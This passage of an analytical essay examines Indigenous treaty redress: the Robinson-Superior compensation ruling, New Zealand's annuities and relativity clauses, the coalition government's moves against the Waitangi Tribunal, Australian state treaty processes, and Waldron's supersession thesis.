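The Huron nations had already settled their claim for past payments in 2023, when Canada and Ontario agreed to pay them $10 billion, half each. Talks with the Superior nations failed, and in January 2025 the two governments set the compensation at $3.6 billion, or about $221,000 for each of some 16,000 people. The Superior nations had asked for $35.7 billion.

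They then asked Justice Hennessy to review the decision. In *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice sets out how widely the estimates of the Crown's net revenue from the land's resources since 1850 differed. All the estimates include interest.

| Estimate | Net revenue |
|---|---|
| Ontario, at trial | a loss of $4.2 billion |
| Ontario, January 2025 | $2.7 billion |
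| Canada, January 2025 | $11.2 billion |
| Superior nations, at trial | $56.9 billion |

Ontario's first figure left no wealth to share. Canada started from the nations' estimate of revenue and expenses, and most of the gap between Canada's figure and the nations' comes from the interest rate. Canada used 5.3 percent a year and the nations used 7.2 percent, which makes a very large difference over 170 years.

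Most of the gap between Canada and Ontario concerns expenses. Ontario's public accounts did not separate the treaty territory from the rest of the province or match expenses to particular resources, so economists had to estimate the territory's share of provincial totals. The accounts also became vaguer after 1945. Ontario included part of the cost of railways and of roads built to bring in settlers in its expenses, and the nations objected that this made them subsidise their own colonisation. Hennessy blamed the poor data on the Crown, which had never kept track of the wealth it had promised to share.

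Canada took 27 percent of its estimate and added $600 million. Ontario took all of its much smaller estimate and added $900 million. Both arrived at $3.6 billion, which is almost the same amount per person as the Huron settlement. Hennessy found this an "implausible coincidence" unless the governments had treated the Huron figure as a ceiling from the start. She also criticised them for sending negotiators who had no authority to make an agreement, and for refusing for months to explain how the Huron settlement would affect their decision.

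She nevertheless let the amount stand in February 2026, because it fell within the range of honourable results. When serious estimates run from below zero to $57 billion, a government can find reasons for almost any sum, so a court that reviews only its reasons will rarely overturn the result. The nations did much better than they would have without the courts, but the party that broke the promise still decided how much compensation to pay. One of the nations, Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg (2026), told its members that it understood they might be disappointed, but that its share of 7.38 percent was secure.

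Neither payment settles what the Crown should pay in future. According to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada, Canada and Ontario are negotiating annuities with both groups of nations. The talks are confidential, and treaty annuities will stay at their present amounts in the meantime, so this one remains $4. The Supreme Court gave the Crown a continuing duty to reconsider the payment but did not turn the clause into a formula, so the parties have to negotiate what that duty requires.

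### New Zealand's fixed annuities

New Zealand's settlements of the 1940s left the government no discretion. The *Taranaki Maori Claims Settlement Act 1944* required it to pay £5,000 every year for land the Crown had confiscated in the nineteenth century. The money was payable "without further appropriation", so later parliaments did not have to vote for it, but the sum was fixed.

Waikato's representatives accepted similar terms in April 1946. The New Zealand Parliament's *Waikato-Maniapoto Maori Claims Settlement Act 1946* describes the money as "in full settlement and discharge of their claims" over confiscated land. A newspaper report from the time, *Wanganui Natives Get Nothing from Big Waikato Grant*, gives the terms as £6,000 a year for 50 years and £5,000 a year after that.

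Inflation reduces what such a payment can buy. If a price index starts at 100 in 1946 and rises by 5 percent a year, it reaches about 1,090 by 1995, when £5,000 buys only what £458 bought at the start. New Zealand's inflation was above 10 percent in many years of the 1970s and 1980s, so the actual loss was probably greater.

Ngāi Tahu's annuity shows that a later review may help little if nobody has to adjust the payment for inflation. According to an anonymous web page, *earlier final settlements*, a 1944 Act entitled the tribe to £10,000 a year for 30 years, and in 1973 the government replaced this with $20,000 a year in perpetuity. New Zealand had exchanged each pound for two dollars in 1967, so the annual amount was unchanged.

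Waikato could reopen its settlement only after Parliament let the Waitangi Tribunal hear historical claims in 1985. The tribe, now called Waikato-Tainui, then negotiated a new settlement worth $170 million. The *Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act 1995* cancelled the annuity and dissolved the board that had received it. At 5 percent interest, $170 million would earn $8.5 million a year, or 850 times the old £5,000 ($10,000). Inflation explains only a small part of that difference. Indexing the annuity would have preserved its purchasing power, but it would still have been a low price for the land.

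### The relativity clauses

In 1994 the government proposed to limit the total cost of all historical settlements to $1 billion, a cap that became known as the fiscal envelope. Waikato-Tainui settled the next year and Ngāi Tahu in 1997, each for $170 million. By settling early, both took the risk that the cap would not hold and that later claimants would get better terms. They protected themselves with relativity clauses, which keep each settlement at a fixed share of the total. Waikato-Tainui's share is 17 percent and Ngāi Tahu's is 16.1 percent.

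The clauses take effect once total redress passes $1 billion in 1994 dollars, and each iwi then receives its percentage of the excess:

top-ups to date = share × (total redress − $1 billion)

If the total reaches $2 billion, Waikato-Tainui is due 17 percent of the second billion, or $170 million. This brings its settlement to $340 million, 17 percent of the new total. Ngāi Tahu is due $161 million. If the total later rises to $2.5 billion, Waikato-Tainui receives a further $85 million. These sums are all in 1994 dollars, so the actual payments are larger.

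The iwi can claim every five years. Te Tari Whakatau's *Waikato-Tainui* (2025) and *Ngāi Tahu* (2025) report the main payments, and government announcements report the others.

| Payment | Waikato-Tainui | Ngāi Tahu |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | $70 million | $68.5 million |
| December 2017 | $190 million | $180 million |
| April 2018, after a dispute | $16.6 million | $18.7 million |
| 2019, after arbitration | $95,000 | – |
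| August 2020, mostly from disputes over 2012 | $2.7 million | $2.6 million |
| December 2022 | $101.5 million | $96.5 million |
| Total | about $381 million | about $366 million |

Each iwi has therefore received more than twice its original settlement in top-ups. Governments led by both main parties have paid, even when the payments attracted criticism. The Spinoff's *Why Ngāi Tahu and Tainui's Treaty payment top-ups are fair and legal* defends them against a press report that implied they were furtive and excessive. Andrew Little, the minister responsible at the time, said that the payments "must be honoured" (Te Ao Māori News' *Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu receive Treaty relativity payments* (2022)).

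The parties have argued mainly over what counts towards the total. Little acknowledged in 2018 that the types of redress had changed since the 1990s, which raised "genuine questions" about what to include (Scoop's *Ngāi Tahu & Waikato-Tainui payments*). McBeth's *Tainui, Ngai Tahu get $35.3M top-up over disputed calculation of relativity mechanism* reports that the iwi had objected to how the Crown valued settlements when the total first passed $1 billion. The iwi and the Crown took their disputes over the 2012 payments to confidential arbitration (Scoop's *Waikato-Tainui relativity adjustment*). The sums paid afterwards were small compared with the main payments, so the formula seems to have kept disagreement fairly narrow. However, because the arbitration was confidential, other iwi and the public can't see how the arbitrators decided what to count.

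The clauses make generous settlements with other iwi more expensive for the Crown, although the top-ups do not come out of those iwi's own redress. Above the threshold, every extra dollar of redress for another iwi costs the Crown about 33 cents more in payments to Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, so a $100 million settlement costs about $133 million. This gives ministers a reason to offer less, but it is hard to tell from outside the negotiations whether they have. Later claimants had no such protection, although some settled for much smaller sums.

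The clauses are also narrower than the Robinson promise. They guarantee each iwi's position relative to other claimants but do not ensure that redress is adequate, so the Crown owes no top-up if it underpays everyone equally. The payments will also stop growing when the last historical claims are settled, whatever happens to the New Zealand economy.

### When does a formula work?

| Condition | Robinson clause | 1940s annuities | Relativity clauses |
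|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable trigger | Poor, since the clause does not define "loss" | None, as the payment never changes | Good, apart from disputes over what to count |
| Data both sides can inspect | Poor, because the Crown kept inadequate accounts | Not needed | Fairly good, since most redress is written into settlements |
| Someone able to enforce it | Courts, but only after a long delay | Parliament, which could also end the payments | Arbitrators |
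| No discretion for the payer | Only up to $4 | Yes | Yes, once the total is agreed |

A measurable trigger is of little use if only the payer keeps the records. Ontario had no reason to keep separate accounts for the treaty territory, since these would only have helped the Anishinaabe prove that the province owed them money. A better clause would have required yearly accounts for the territory and let the Anishinaabe audit them. It could also have set the interest rate for late payment, which would have removed tens of billions of dollars from the later dispute and made delay less attractive.

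Enforcement must be both possible and quick. The relativity disputes over 2012 were slow to resolve, taking about eight years, but the Superior nations waited a quarter of a century from filing their suit to the 2026 ruling.

Removing the payer's discretion is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the payer has to agree to it. Robinson might have accepted a small fixed percentage, since he expected the land to yield very little, even if the Supreme Court is right that he would never have offered an uncapped share of revenue. New Zealand accepted the relativity clauses when it still hoped to keep the settlement total within $1 billion, and below that total the clauses would have cost it nothing. In both cases, the weaker party's best chance to get a firm formula came when the stronger party thought the formula would cost it little or nothing.

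Even a firm formula can miss much of the wealth it was meant to share. In 1913 Ontario received about 30 percent of its revenue directly from mining, forestry, land and water. By 2020 the share was less than 1 percent, partly because the economy had diversified and governments had begun to tax the incomes and profits of people and companies that used those resources. If Robinson had promised the Anishinaabe a fixed percentage of mining and timber fees, they could have enforced it easily, but much of the wealth from their land would have gone to the Crown as taxes outside the formula. They would have had to renegotiate what the percentage applied to, and the Crown would have had little reason to agree unless the treaty obliged it to.

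## Can a redress institution survive a government that wants to end it?

In November 2023 New Zealand's National Party formed a government with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First, which both wanted the Treaty of Waitangi to carry less weight in law. National promised ACT that it would support a bill to redefine the Treaty principles, but only as far as a select committee. It promised New Zealand First a review of the statutes that mention those principles and changes to the Act governing the Waitangi Tribunal. By September 2026 both smaller parties were campaigning to abolish the Tribunal.

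### A summons for a minister

The first clash was over child protection. Section 7AA of the Oranga Tamariki Act required the child protection agency to work with iwi and to reduce disparities for Māori children. Karen Chhour, the Minister for Children and an ACT member of Parliament, planned to repeal it because she thought it led social workers to put a child's ancestry ahead of safety. Chhour is Māori and spent part of her childhood in state care.

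The Tribunal opened an urgent inquiry and asked Chhour to explain the evidence for the repeal. She declined, and in April 2024 the Tribunal summoned her. The High Court set the summons aside, on the principle that courts and Parliament should respect each other's roles. On 13 May the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and held that the Tribunal could lawfully summon a minister. The government introduced the repeal bill the same day. The bill ended the Tribunal's authority over the subject, so Chhour never had to appear.

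The claimants won the legal point too late to use it. The dispute also gave the Tribunal's critics in government a grievance. Shane Jones of New Zealand First compared the Tribunal to a star chamber, and David Seymour, the ACT leader, suggested that it might need winding up.

A government can also change a tribunal through the members its ministers appoint. Later in 2024 the government appointed Richard Prebble, a former leader of ACT, who resigned after a few months because he disagreed with how the Tribunal interpreted the Treaty.

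In May 2025 the government began its promised review of the Tribunal's Act, with an advisory group led by the barrister Bruce Gray. The coalition agreement referred to returning the Tribunal's inquiries to the Act's "original intent". Taken literally, this would have defeated the government's purpose, because the Tribunal's original job was to examine current policy, the kind of inquiry ministers most dislike.

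### The Treaty Principles Bill

Parliament has never defined the Treaty principles, and Seymour's bill would have replaced the work of the courts and the Tribunal with a definition. Its purpose, according to a select committee notice reproduced in McGuinness Institute's *Principles of the Treaty of Waitangi Bill* (2026), was to set out the principles in legislation and require people to use them, where relevant, when interpreting other laws. The bill had three principles:

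1. The government has full power to govern, and Parliament has full power to make laws.
2. The Crown recognises the rights that hapū and iwi had when they signed the Treaty. Where those differ from everyone else's rights, it recognises them only if a settlement of historical claims provides for them.
3. Everyone is equal before the law.

The bill would have taken effect only if a referendum confirmed it. Seymour argued that unelected judges and officials had invented the existing principles, and that the public should decide something so important. Opponents replied that the bill's principles matched neither text of the Treaty, and that a majority should not be able to rewrite an agreement with a minority that had not consented. More than 40 King's Counsel, the most senior barristers, asked the government to abandon the bill. Jenny Shipley, a former National prime minister, warned that it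 invited civil war.

The democratic argument has some force against the judges, who derived the principles themselves. But it depends on the Treaty being a matter for voters as a whole. Māori are one of the Treaty's two parties but less than a fifth of the population, so a referendum would have let the other party's voters decide what both had promised.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Treaty Principles Bill*, the bill passed its first reading by 68 votes to 54 on 14 November 2024. That month, protesters walked and drove from the far north to Wellington over nine days, and police estimated the crowd at Parliament at about 42,000. The select committee then received some 300,000 written submissions, about 90 percent of which opposed the bill. Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025.

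Only ACT's 11 members voted for the bill, and the other 112 voted against it. There had never been a majority for passing it, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had said well before the march that National would vote it down after the committee stage. The protest therefore did not create the majority against the bill, but it probably made it much harder for National to change its mind, and it may discourage other parties from trying the same thing.

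### Lowering the standard

The clause review drew smaller crowds but came closer to changing the law. Courts can enforce the principles only through these clauses, so whoever rewrites the clauses decides how much of the Treaty is enforceable.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty*, the review began in 2024 with 28 Acts and ended with 19. On 23 February 2026 the Cabinet decided that none of these should set a standard higher than "take into account". Some had required officials to "give effect to" the principles, which means acting consistently with them. An official who must only take the principles into account has to consider them but can then decide against them. The Cabinet also proposed to repeal clauses in six Acts, covering matters such as energy efficiency, organic food, plant varieties and smoking, although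 two of the repeals would only remove duplicates.

Paul Goldsmith, the justice minister, explained in the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026) that over 30 or 40 years Parliament had variously told officials to honour the principles, have regard to them, give effect to them or take them into account. He wanted one form of words so that people would know what the law required and could comply more easily.

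That is a reasonable aim, but it does not explain why the single standard had to be a weak one, since the Cabinet could have made the law equally consistent by choosing "give effect to" throughout. His officials had not proposed the idea either. The Spinoff's *Treaty clauses to be weakened repealed despite officials warning of significant risks* describes the four options they gave him:

- leave the clauses alone and review each one when its Act next came up for revision
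- keep the clauses and give officials clearer guidance
- replace general wording with specific duties or specific Māori rights
- remove the clauses altogether

Goldsmith added a fifth option late in the process, which capped the duty at "take into account". The third option, specific duties, would have better served the review's stated purpose. A Cabinet paper published by the Ministry of Justice records that purpose as making clear how the Treaty applies under each law. "Take into account" sets how much weight an official must give the Treaty, but doesn't specify what the Treaty requires in a decision about seeds or statistics. Specific duties have a drawback too, because they cover only what the drafters foresaw. The Cabinet did choose specific wording for two clauses, one on hazardous substances and one on official data.

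On 2 April Goldsmith and Jones wrote to two representatives of the National Iwi Chairs Forum, a body of tribal leaders, to tell them what the Cabinet had decided. The Cabinet had made the main decisions five weeks earlier. Te Ao Māori News' *As damaging as the Treaty Principles Bill* (2026) quotes a government assurance that the legislation would go through "a full select committee process".

### The Tribunal's findings of July 2026

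Claimants from Ngāti Hine, a northern people, took the matter to the Tribunal on 21 April. The Crown opposed an urgent hearing, but 31 submissions supported one, and Chief Judge Caren Fox granted it on 6 May. A panel of three heard the case over two days in June. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) published its report on 31 July, just over three months after receiving the claim.

The Tribunal found that the Cabinet had breached the principles of good government and active protection. The reasons for the change were flawed, and ministers had no evidence to support them. They had not found out how the changes would affect Māori, and had put their coalition agreement ahead of informed policy. They had also made the main decisions without meaningful engagement with Māori, which the Tribunal considered inconsistent with the honour of the Crown.

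The Tribunal also found that if Parliament enacted the changes, the Crown would breach the principles of active protection, equity and redress, which could worsen health and environmental outcomes for Māori. If ministers did not design the changes jointly with Māori, the Crown would also breach the principle of partnership. In the Tribunal's view, some harm had already occurred because public servants had received a strong signal that they could give the Treaty less weight.

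These forecasts are harder to assess than the findings about process. To support them, the Waitangi Tribunal compared what happens under a strong clause, a weakened one and none at all. Its examples of weakened clauses come from three statutes, on child protection, smoking and health. The first is the law behind the dispute with Chhour, and ministers wanted further changes to the other two, so the examples are relevant, but they cannot isolate the effect of the wording. The government abolished the separate Māori health authority in 2024 and also repealed strict new limits on tobacco sales. If Māori health suffers, the loss of those policies may matter more than the change to a clause. The Crown also chose not to cross-examine the witnesses, so their evidence was largely untested.

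The criticism of the process does not depend on any forecast. Ministers decided first and consulted afterwards, as their own timetable shows.

The Tribunal recommended that the Crown pause the reforms and not repeal or weaken any clause. If ministers went ahead, it said, they should give the bill more than an ordinary committee hearing and ask the bodies that manage settlements how it would affect them. The Tribunal also reserved the right to return to the subject if the changes became law.

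The government refused to stop. Te Ao Māori News reports that one argument in its defence was that voters who disagreed could reject it in November. Rawiri Waititi, co-leader of the Māori rights party Te Pāti Māori, instead wanted Parliament to entrench te Tiriti so that an ordinary majority could not override it. He also wanted Parliament to create a Treaty commissioner. 1News' *'Damaging effect'* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Luke Fitzmaurice-Brown, who would let the courts enforce te Tiriti directly, as courts elsewhere enforce constitutions. He called the present reliance on clauses a "compromise approach" that had lasted 50 years.

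Elections are a poor remedy for a small people with a complaint about the majority. They are also an imprecise remedy for anyone, since few people choose a government over the wording of a single law such as the Plant Variety Rights Act.

### A rush before the election

Goldsmith had planned to introduce a bill in the first quarter of 2026, but by May it was not expected before August. Tukaki (2026) reports in *TE TIRITI RIDES INTO PARLIAMENT* that in September riders on horseback carried a petition to Parliament against the changes. They brought the concerns of Ngāti Kahungunu, an iwi from the east coast of the North Island.

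That same week the government was passing laws under urgency, a procedure that shortens or skips the usual stages. *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (Tukaki, 2026) describes three new bills aimed at Treaty references. Parliament held its last sitting before the election on 23 September. *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (News Wire, 2026) reports that more than 60 bills were unfinished and would lapse. That left no time for the full select committee process that ministers had promised in April, which normally takes months. A new Parliament can revive a lapsed bill by a simple vote, so delay protects the clauses only if the next majority does not want to change them.

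### Two plans to end the Tribunal

ACT announced its policy first, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *ACT reveals plan to end Waitangi Tribunal*, and campaigned on "winding up" the Tribunal. New Zealand First followed on 26 September. News Wire's *NZ First promises to abolish the Waitangi Tribunal* (2026) quotes from a speech in Tauranga by the party's leader, Winston Peters, who promised a bill within 100 days of the election to abolish the Tribunal "immediately" and replace it with a Treaty of Waitangi Completion Commission. The commission would finish the claims filed before the 2008 deadline and then close. Claims about current policy would go elsewhere.

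Peters's commission would resemble the American Indian Claims Commission, another temporary body for old claims. The plan's appeal for taxpayers is that it promises to end a process that has lasted four decades. But it would leave Māori without a specialist body to hear complaints about the Crown's future actions, including any failure to carry out settlements. It would in effect abolish the Tribunal's original function and keep only the work that Parliament added later.

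New Zealand First also wanted to speed up the largest remaining settlement. Jones, its deputy leader, promised a bill that would make Ngāpuhi settle as one commercial entity and omit any reference to the sovereignty of its hapū, according to News Wire's *NZ First bill would force single Ngāpuhi Treaty settlement* (2026). He objected to spending more public money on rival groups within the iwi. Labour called the idea nonsense, and National was noncommittal. Jones is from the north, where many people share his frustration after two decades of failed talks. But a settlement closes claims because the claimants have agreed to it. If Parliament imposed the terms, the hapū that rejected them would still have their original grievance and would also have one about the statute.

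### The election of 7 November

The 2026 election did not settle the matter. *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) gives the official count of 27 November.

| Party | Seats | Position on the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | Leads the coalition |
| ACT | 13 | Wind it up |
| New Zealand First | 12 | Replace it with a temporary commission |
| Labour, Greens and Te Pāti Māori | 58 | In opposition |
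| Opportunity | 7 | Leave it alone |

The three coalition parties hold 65 of the 130 seats in New Zealand's Parliament, where a tied vote fails. Even voting together, they could not abolish the Tribunal unless a member outside the coalition supported them or abstained. The Opportunity Party, a centrist party new to Parliament, now decides whether the coalition can govern. *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) lists leaving the Tribunal alone among the party's conditions.

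The coalition narrowly missed a majority. National lost the Wairarapa seat by 81 votes and Hamilton East by 173. It had already won more local seats than its share of the party vote entitled it to, and each extra one enlarges Parliament, so holding either seat would have given the coalition 66 of 131. National might still have refused to abolish the Tribunal, but its partners could have made abolition a condition of their support.

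Luxon, now caretaker prime minister, promised during the campaign not to work with Opportunity, but he held talks with its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November (The Straits Times, *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong*, 2026). Seymour wants all four parties to negotiate with one another and criticises setting bottom lines. New Zealand First had ruled out Opportunity, and one of Wong's conditions is that Peters not be foreign minister. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thinks a government is unlikely to form before the new year. A second election is possible if the talks fail.

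Iwi leaders have tried to influence the outcome. On 1 December the National Iwi Chairs Forum, which represents 94 tribal bodies, published a letter urging New Zealand First to negotiate with Labour. It warned that a coalition including ACT "risks undermining durable Treaty Settlements and escalating unnecessary legal action", as News Wire's *Iwi chairs urge New Zealand First to talk to Labour* (2026) reports. Labour has rejected the idea. New Zealand First also wants to abolish the Tribunal, so the chairs evidently consider ACT the greater danger.

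### Queensland and Victoria

Two Australian states show how quickly a government can end a newer institution. Australia has never had a treaty with its Indigenous peoples comparable to New Zealand's, but several states began working towards treaties in the past decade.

Queensland's parliament passed its Path to Treaty Act in May 2023 with the support of the conservative opposition. The Act created an institute to prepare First Nations for negotiations and an inquiry to record the history of colonisation. In October 2023 Australians, including about two-thirds of Queensland's voters, rejected a proposal to put an Indigenous advisory body in the national constitution. The opposition withdrew its support for the treaty law within days. It won the state election of October 2024 and repealed the Act before the end of November, in a bill that also dealt with the Brisbane Olympics. Queensland has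 no upper house to slow a bill down, and the inquiry had held only its first hearings when the Act was repealed.

In this case, all-party support did not protect the institution once the politics had changed. The law was 18 months old, and no First Nation had yet concluded a treaty under it. Few people had benefited from it, and the government lost nothing by ending it.

Victoria got further. In 2018 it passed a law to start the treaty process, and Aboriginal Victorians elected an assembly the next year. After a year of formal negotiations, the state parliament passed the Statewide Treaty Act in October 2025, and the two sides signed the treaty on 13 November. The Act turns the assembly into a permanent body, Gellung Warl, which advises the government and parliament, continues truth-telling and holds the government to account, but can't veto laws.

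The Liberal and National parties withdrew their support for the process in early 2024, voted against the Act and promised to repeal it within 100 days of taking office. The treaty therefore faced its first test at the state election of 28 November 2026, barely a year after the signing. A Labor government would keep the Act. A Liberal–National government would have to get a repeal through both houses, and proportional representation usually gives small parties the balance of power in the upper house. Repeal in Victoria would also be a graver step than it was in Queensland, because Victoria would be abrogating a treaty it had signed, whereas the Queensland parliament stopped a procedure before it had led to one.

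### Ordinary statutes and constitutions

| Institution or agreement | Begun | Who can end it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waitangi Tribunal | 1975 | A majority in one house | In place, with two parties pledged to abolish it |
| Māori Health Authority | 2022 | A majority in one house | Abolished in 2024 |
| Queensland's treaty law | 2023 | A majority in one house | Repealed in 2024 |
| Victoria's statewide treaty | 2025 | Majorities in two houses | Opposition parties promised repeal |
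| Canada's modern treaties | 1975 | The parties together, or a constitutional amendment | In force |

Section 35 of Canada's constitution makes the country's modern treaties safer. A government that disliked the Nisga'a treaty's joint fisheries committee could not abolish it simply by passing a bill.

But section 35 does not protect every Canadian institution that deals with treaties. Parliament created the Specific Claims Tribunal and the new Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation by ordinary statute, and it can abolish either the same way. A future government hostile to the commissioner could do as Queensland's did and repeal the statute. Canada's treaty partners would still have their rights and could sue to enforce them, whereas Māori would often have no court to go to if they lost the Waitangi Tribunal.

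New Zealand has no single written constitution to hold such a protection, but it does entrench a few rules about elections, such as the voting age. Changing those rules takes the votes of three-quarters of the members of Parliament or a referendum. The section that imposes this requirement is not itself entrenched, so in theory an ordinary majority could repeal it and then change the rules. No majority has done this, probably because voters and other parties would regard it as cheating. Waititi's proposal would give te Tiriti the same kind of protection, which would depend on politicians continuing to respect it.

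### What protected the Tribunal?

The law gave the Tribunal little protection, because Parliament can repeal the Tribunal's Act in an afternoon under urgency. The courts protected it somewhat more by upholding its powers against a minister, but they had to apply whatever statute Parliament left in force. In 2024 the government made their ruling useless on the day they gave it.

Votes mattered most at the two decisive moments. The Treaty Principles Bill failed because ACT's partners would not pass it, and in November 2026 the coalition fell one seat short. New Zealand's voting system can help protect a redress institution because it rarely gives one party a majority, which allows a party with seven seats to insist on a condition. But the same system put the Treaty on the agenda in 2023, when ACT and New Zealand First each won less than a tenth of the vote and got their bill and their review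 in return for joining a coalition. Whether a small party rescues the institution or endangers it depends on which one holds the balance of power, and that is a matter of luck.

The effect of protest is harder to judge. Protest worked best against a bill that was simple to explain and whose sponsor had few allies. It has done less to protect the Treaty clauses, which are technical and scattered across 19 Acts. If that is right, a government that wants to weaken the Treaty has good reason to do it through drafting changes rather than a single dramatic bill.

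The consequences of disturbing settlements have probably done more to protect the Tribunal than is visible. In their coalition agreement, National and New Zealand First exempted statutes tied to "full and final" settlements from the clause review. Officials later excluded the Tribunal's own Act and the State-Owned Enterprises Act as well, reasoning that such laws could underpin specific agreements between the Crown and Māori. The Tribunal's power to order the return of Crown land came from one such agreement. If Parliament abolished the Tribunal without giving this power to another body, the state companies would keep the land they received and Māori would lose what they got in return.

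The same ministers also continued to settle claims. The New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* (2026) names Goldsmith as the member in charge. The Crown signed the deed of settlement on 2 May 2026, the day after the press reported details of the clause changes, and the settlement became law on 10 September. Ministers want the remaining claims settled, and claimants are less likely to sign with a Crown that is breaking earlier agreements. That gives iwi who have not yet settled some leverage, though it will shrink as fewer claims remain.

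## Should a settlement ever be final?

New Zealand has settled some claims twice. Tribes that accepted annuities in the 1940s later negotiated much larger settlements. If a people can reopen a settlement after fifty years, a government may doubt that it is worth paying for one. *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, makes the best-known argument for letting old claims lapse. Waldron is a New Zealander whose great-grandfather laboured on the big South Island sheep farms, on land that Ngāi Tahu had sold on terms the Waitangi Tribunal condemned. He is sure this background affects his views.

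### Waterholes in a drought

Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, restates the argument using an example from the 1992 article. Several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. The argument has five steps:

1. What a group may keep for itself depends on circumstances. While everyone has enough water, group G may turn its neighbours away. If a drought leaves G's waterhole as the only one in the area, G has to share it.
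2. Circumstances therefore also affect what counts as an unjust intrusion, since to intrude is to use what the owners may keep for themselves.
3. Group F intrudes in a time of plenty. Out of greed, it forces G to share its water and refuses to share its own. This is unjust.
4. The drought comes, and F's own waterhole dries up. G would now have to admit F even if F had never intruded.
5. F's use of the waterhole is therefore no longer unjust. Waldron calls the injustice "superseded".

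The original intrusion was still wrong, and Waldron concludes only that supersession can happen. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes his warning that "it does not follow that it always happens".

The logic is hard to fault, so the dispute is mostly about whether colonised countries resemble the plain. Waldron points to New Zealand's much larger population, its many mixed marriages and the farming methods that have made hill country productive. He finds it incredible that justice there still requires what it required at first contact. But while a larger population makes land scarcer, better farming lets each acre support more people, and returning a state forest to a tribe would not deprive anyone of something they need to survive. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that unjust distributions may become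 just only "in certain limited circumstances", and doubts that these apply to the colonisation of Australia.

Someone also has to decide which changes matter. Christie, an Inuvialuit legal scholar, objects that arguments of this kind push aside Indigenous law and morality in British Columbia. Waldron later accepted, in a reply to critics, that his account of people's links to land was thin and that Indigenous understandings should supplement it.

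Waldron makes two further arguments. The Cree legal scholar Douglas Sanderson set out to rebut both in an article whose abstract appears in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011). The first argument is that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, so nobody knows how to put the victims where they would have been. The second is that entitlements fade, because people who lost their land generations ago no longer build their lives around it. Uncertainty about the past is a better reason to dispute the size of a claim than to reject it, and courts routinely estimate losses. The second argument is weak for a people like Ngāi Tahu, who first complained in 1849 and were still pressing the claim in 1986.

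### What the argument does not license

Waldron mainly opposes reversion, in which land and authority would return to the former owners' descendants as if the descendants had been entitled to them all along. He thinks apologies are due, and perhaps at least symbolic compensation. He does not think time alone can make a wrong right, and his argument does not permit anyone to take land now. People should stop or reverse an unjust act, and the chance that its results may one day be just is "not even the scintilla of a reason" to let those results stand.

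Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes returning what was taken from compensating for the wrong of taking it, and argues that changed circumstances can end only the claim to have it returned. The drought may oblige G to share its waterhole, but F still owes G for the years of forced sharing before the drought. Waldron later agreed that the claim to compensation survives, and that the amount owed can grow, like an unpaid debt with interest. The distinction matters in New Zealand, where much of the redress is compensation.

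Critics also question how much F gains from the drought. Suppose the waterhole yields 100 barrels a day, of which G needs 50 and F needs 30. F's need gives it a claim to 30 barrels, and neither group needs the remaining 20. The philosopher Julio Montero argues that need may entitle F to use the waterhole without making F an owner, and that F may have to leave if water returns elsewhere. On that view, the 20 spare barrels still belong to G. Waldron resists automatically reducing F's share because of its past wrongdoing, and thinks the two groups should share the water as though they were a new community.

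Reibold (2019), in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, separates property into several rights, including benefit and control. This distinction helps explain the disagreement, because a drought might oblige G to share the benefit of the waterhole but still leave G in control of it. Many Indigenous peoples want authority over their territory as well as income from it, so the supersession argument could defeat their claim to the income without defeating their claim to authority.

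### When the taker caused the change

In the basic example, nobody caused the drought. Waldron then changes the story so that F is partly to blame for its own need. If F had stayed at its own waterhole, it could have moved west to another when that one dried up, but by settling beside G it has put itself too far from any other water. G still has to share until F can safely leave, because F now has infant children who have done nothing wrong and would die on the journey. This is so even if, as some people would say, the intruders deserve to go thirsty. Waldron concludes that a wrong can help to create the circumstances that supersede it.

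This variation is the closest to New Zealand, where the main change is the growth of the settler population, much of it on land that the Crown obtained by breaching the Treaty. It also seems to reward a people that expects to grow, because they could seize land, fill it with families and wait. Waldron answers that justice does not allow us to wrong innocent people to deter others. Refusing the children water to discourage future intruders would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals.

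The answer protects the children, but not the adults who brought them. G can give every child water and still charge F for it. If F had blocked the other waterholes, G could charge for those too. A bill at least as large as F's gains would remove the incentive to intrude without letting anyone go thirsty, but real awards have been far smaller.

Waldron's advice to reverse injustices promptly is also of little use to people who have no forum to hear their claims. The Sioux waited decades for permission to sue over the Black Hills, and Māori waited even longer for a tribunal that could hear historical claims. Meanwhile, towns and farms grew up on the land. If such changes weaken a claim, a government that refused to hear it should not benefit from the delay.

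### Can a treaty expire?

Unlike F and G, Māori and the Crown made promises to each other. In *The Half-Life of Treaties*, Waldron (2006) asks whether a promise keeps its terms binding after circumstances change. He starts with John Stuart Mill. In 1870, after Russia repudiated a treaty that kept its navy out of the Black Sea, Mill wrote that "no treaty is fit to be perpetual". He thought nations should make treaties only for limited periods, because nobody can foresee when keeping a promise will become wrong or unwise.

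A narrower rule in international law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets strict conditions, and the International Court of Justice refused to apply the rule in both cases Waldron discusses. He applies it to the Treaty of Waitangi as a thought experiment and does not urge the government to repudiate the Treaty. He points out that in 1840 chiefs governed their people and provided for them. The state has since taken over welfare and much else, and many Māori live in cities with little connection to an iwi. He suggests that the Treaty's guarantee of chiefly authority may therefore have lost most of its meaning.

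The Crown would have trouble meeting the conditions in Article 62.

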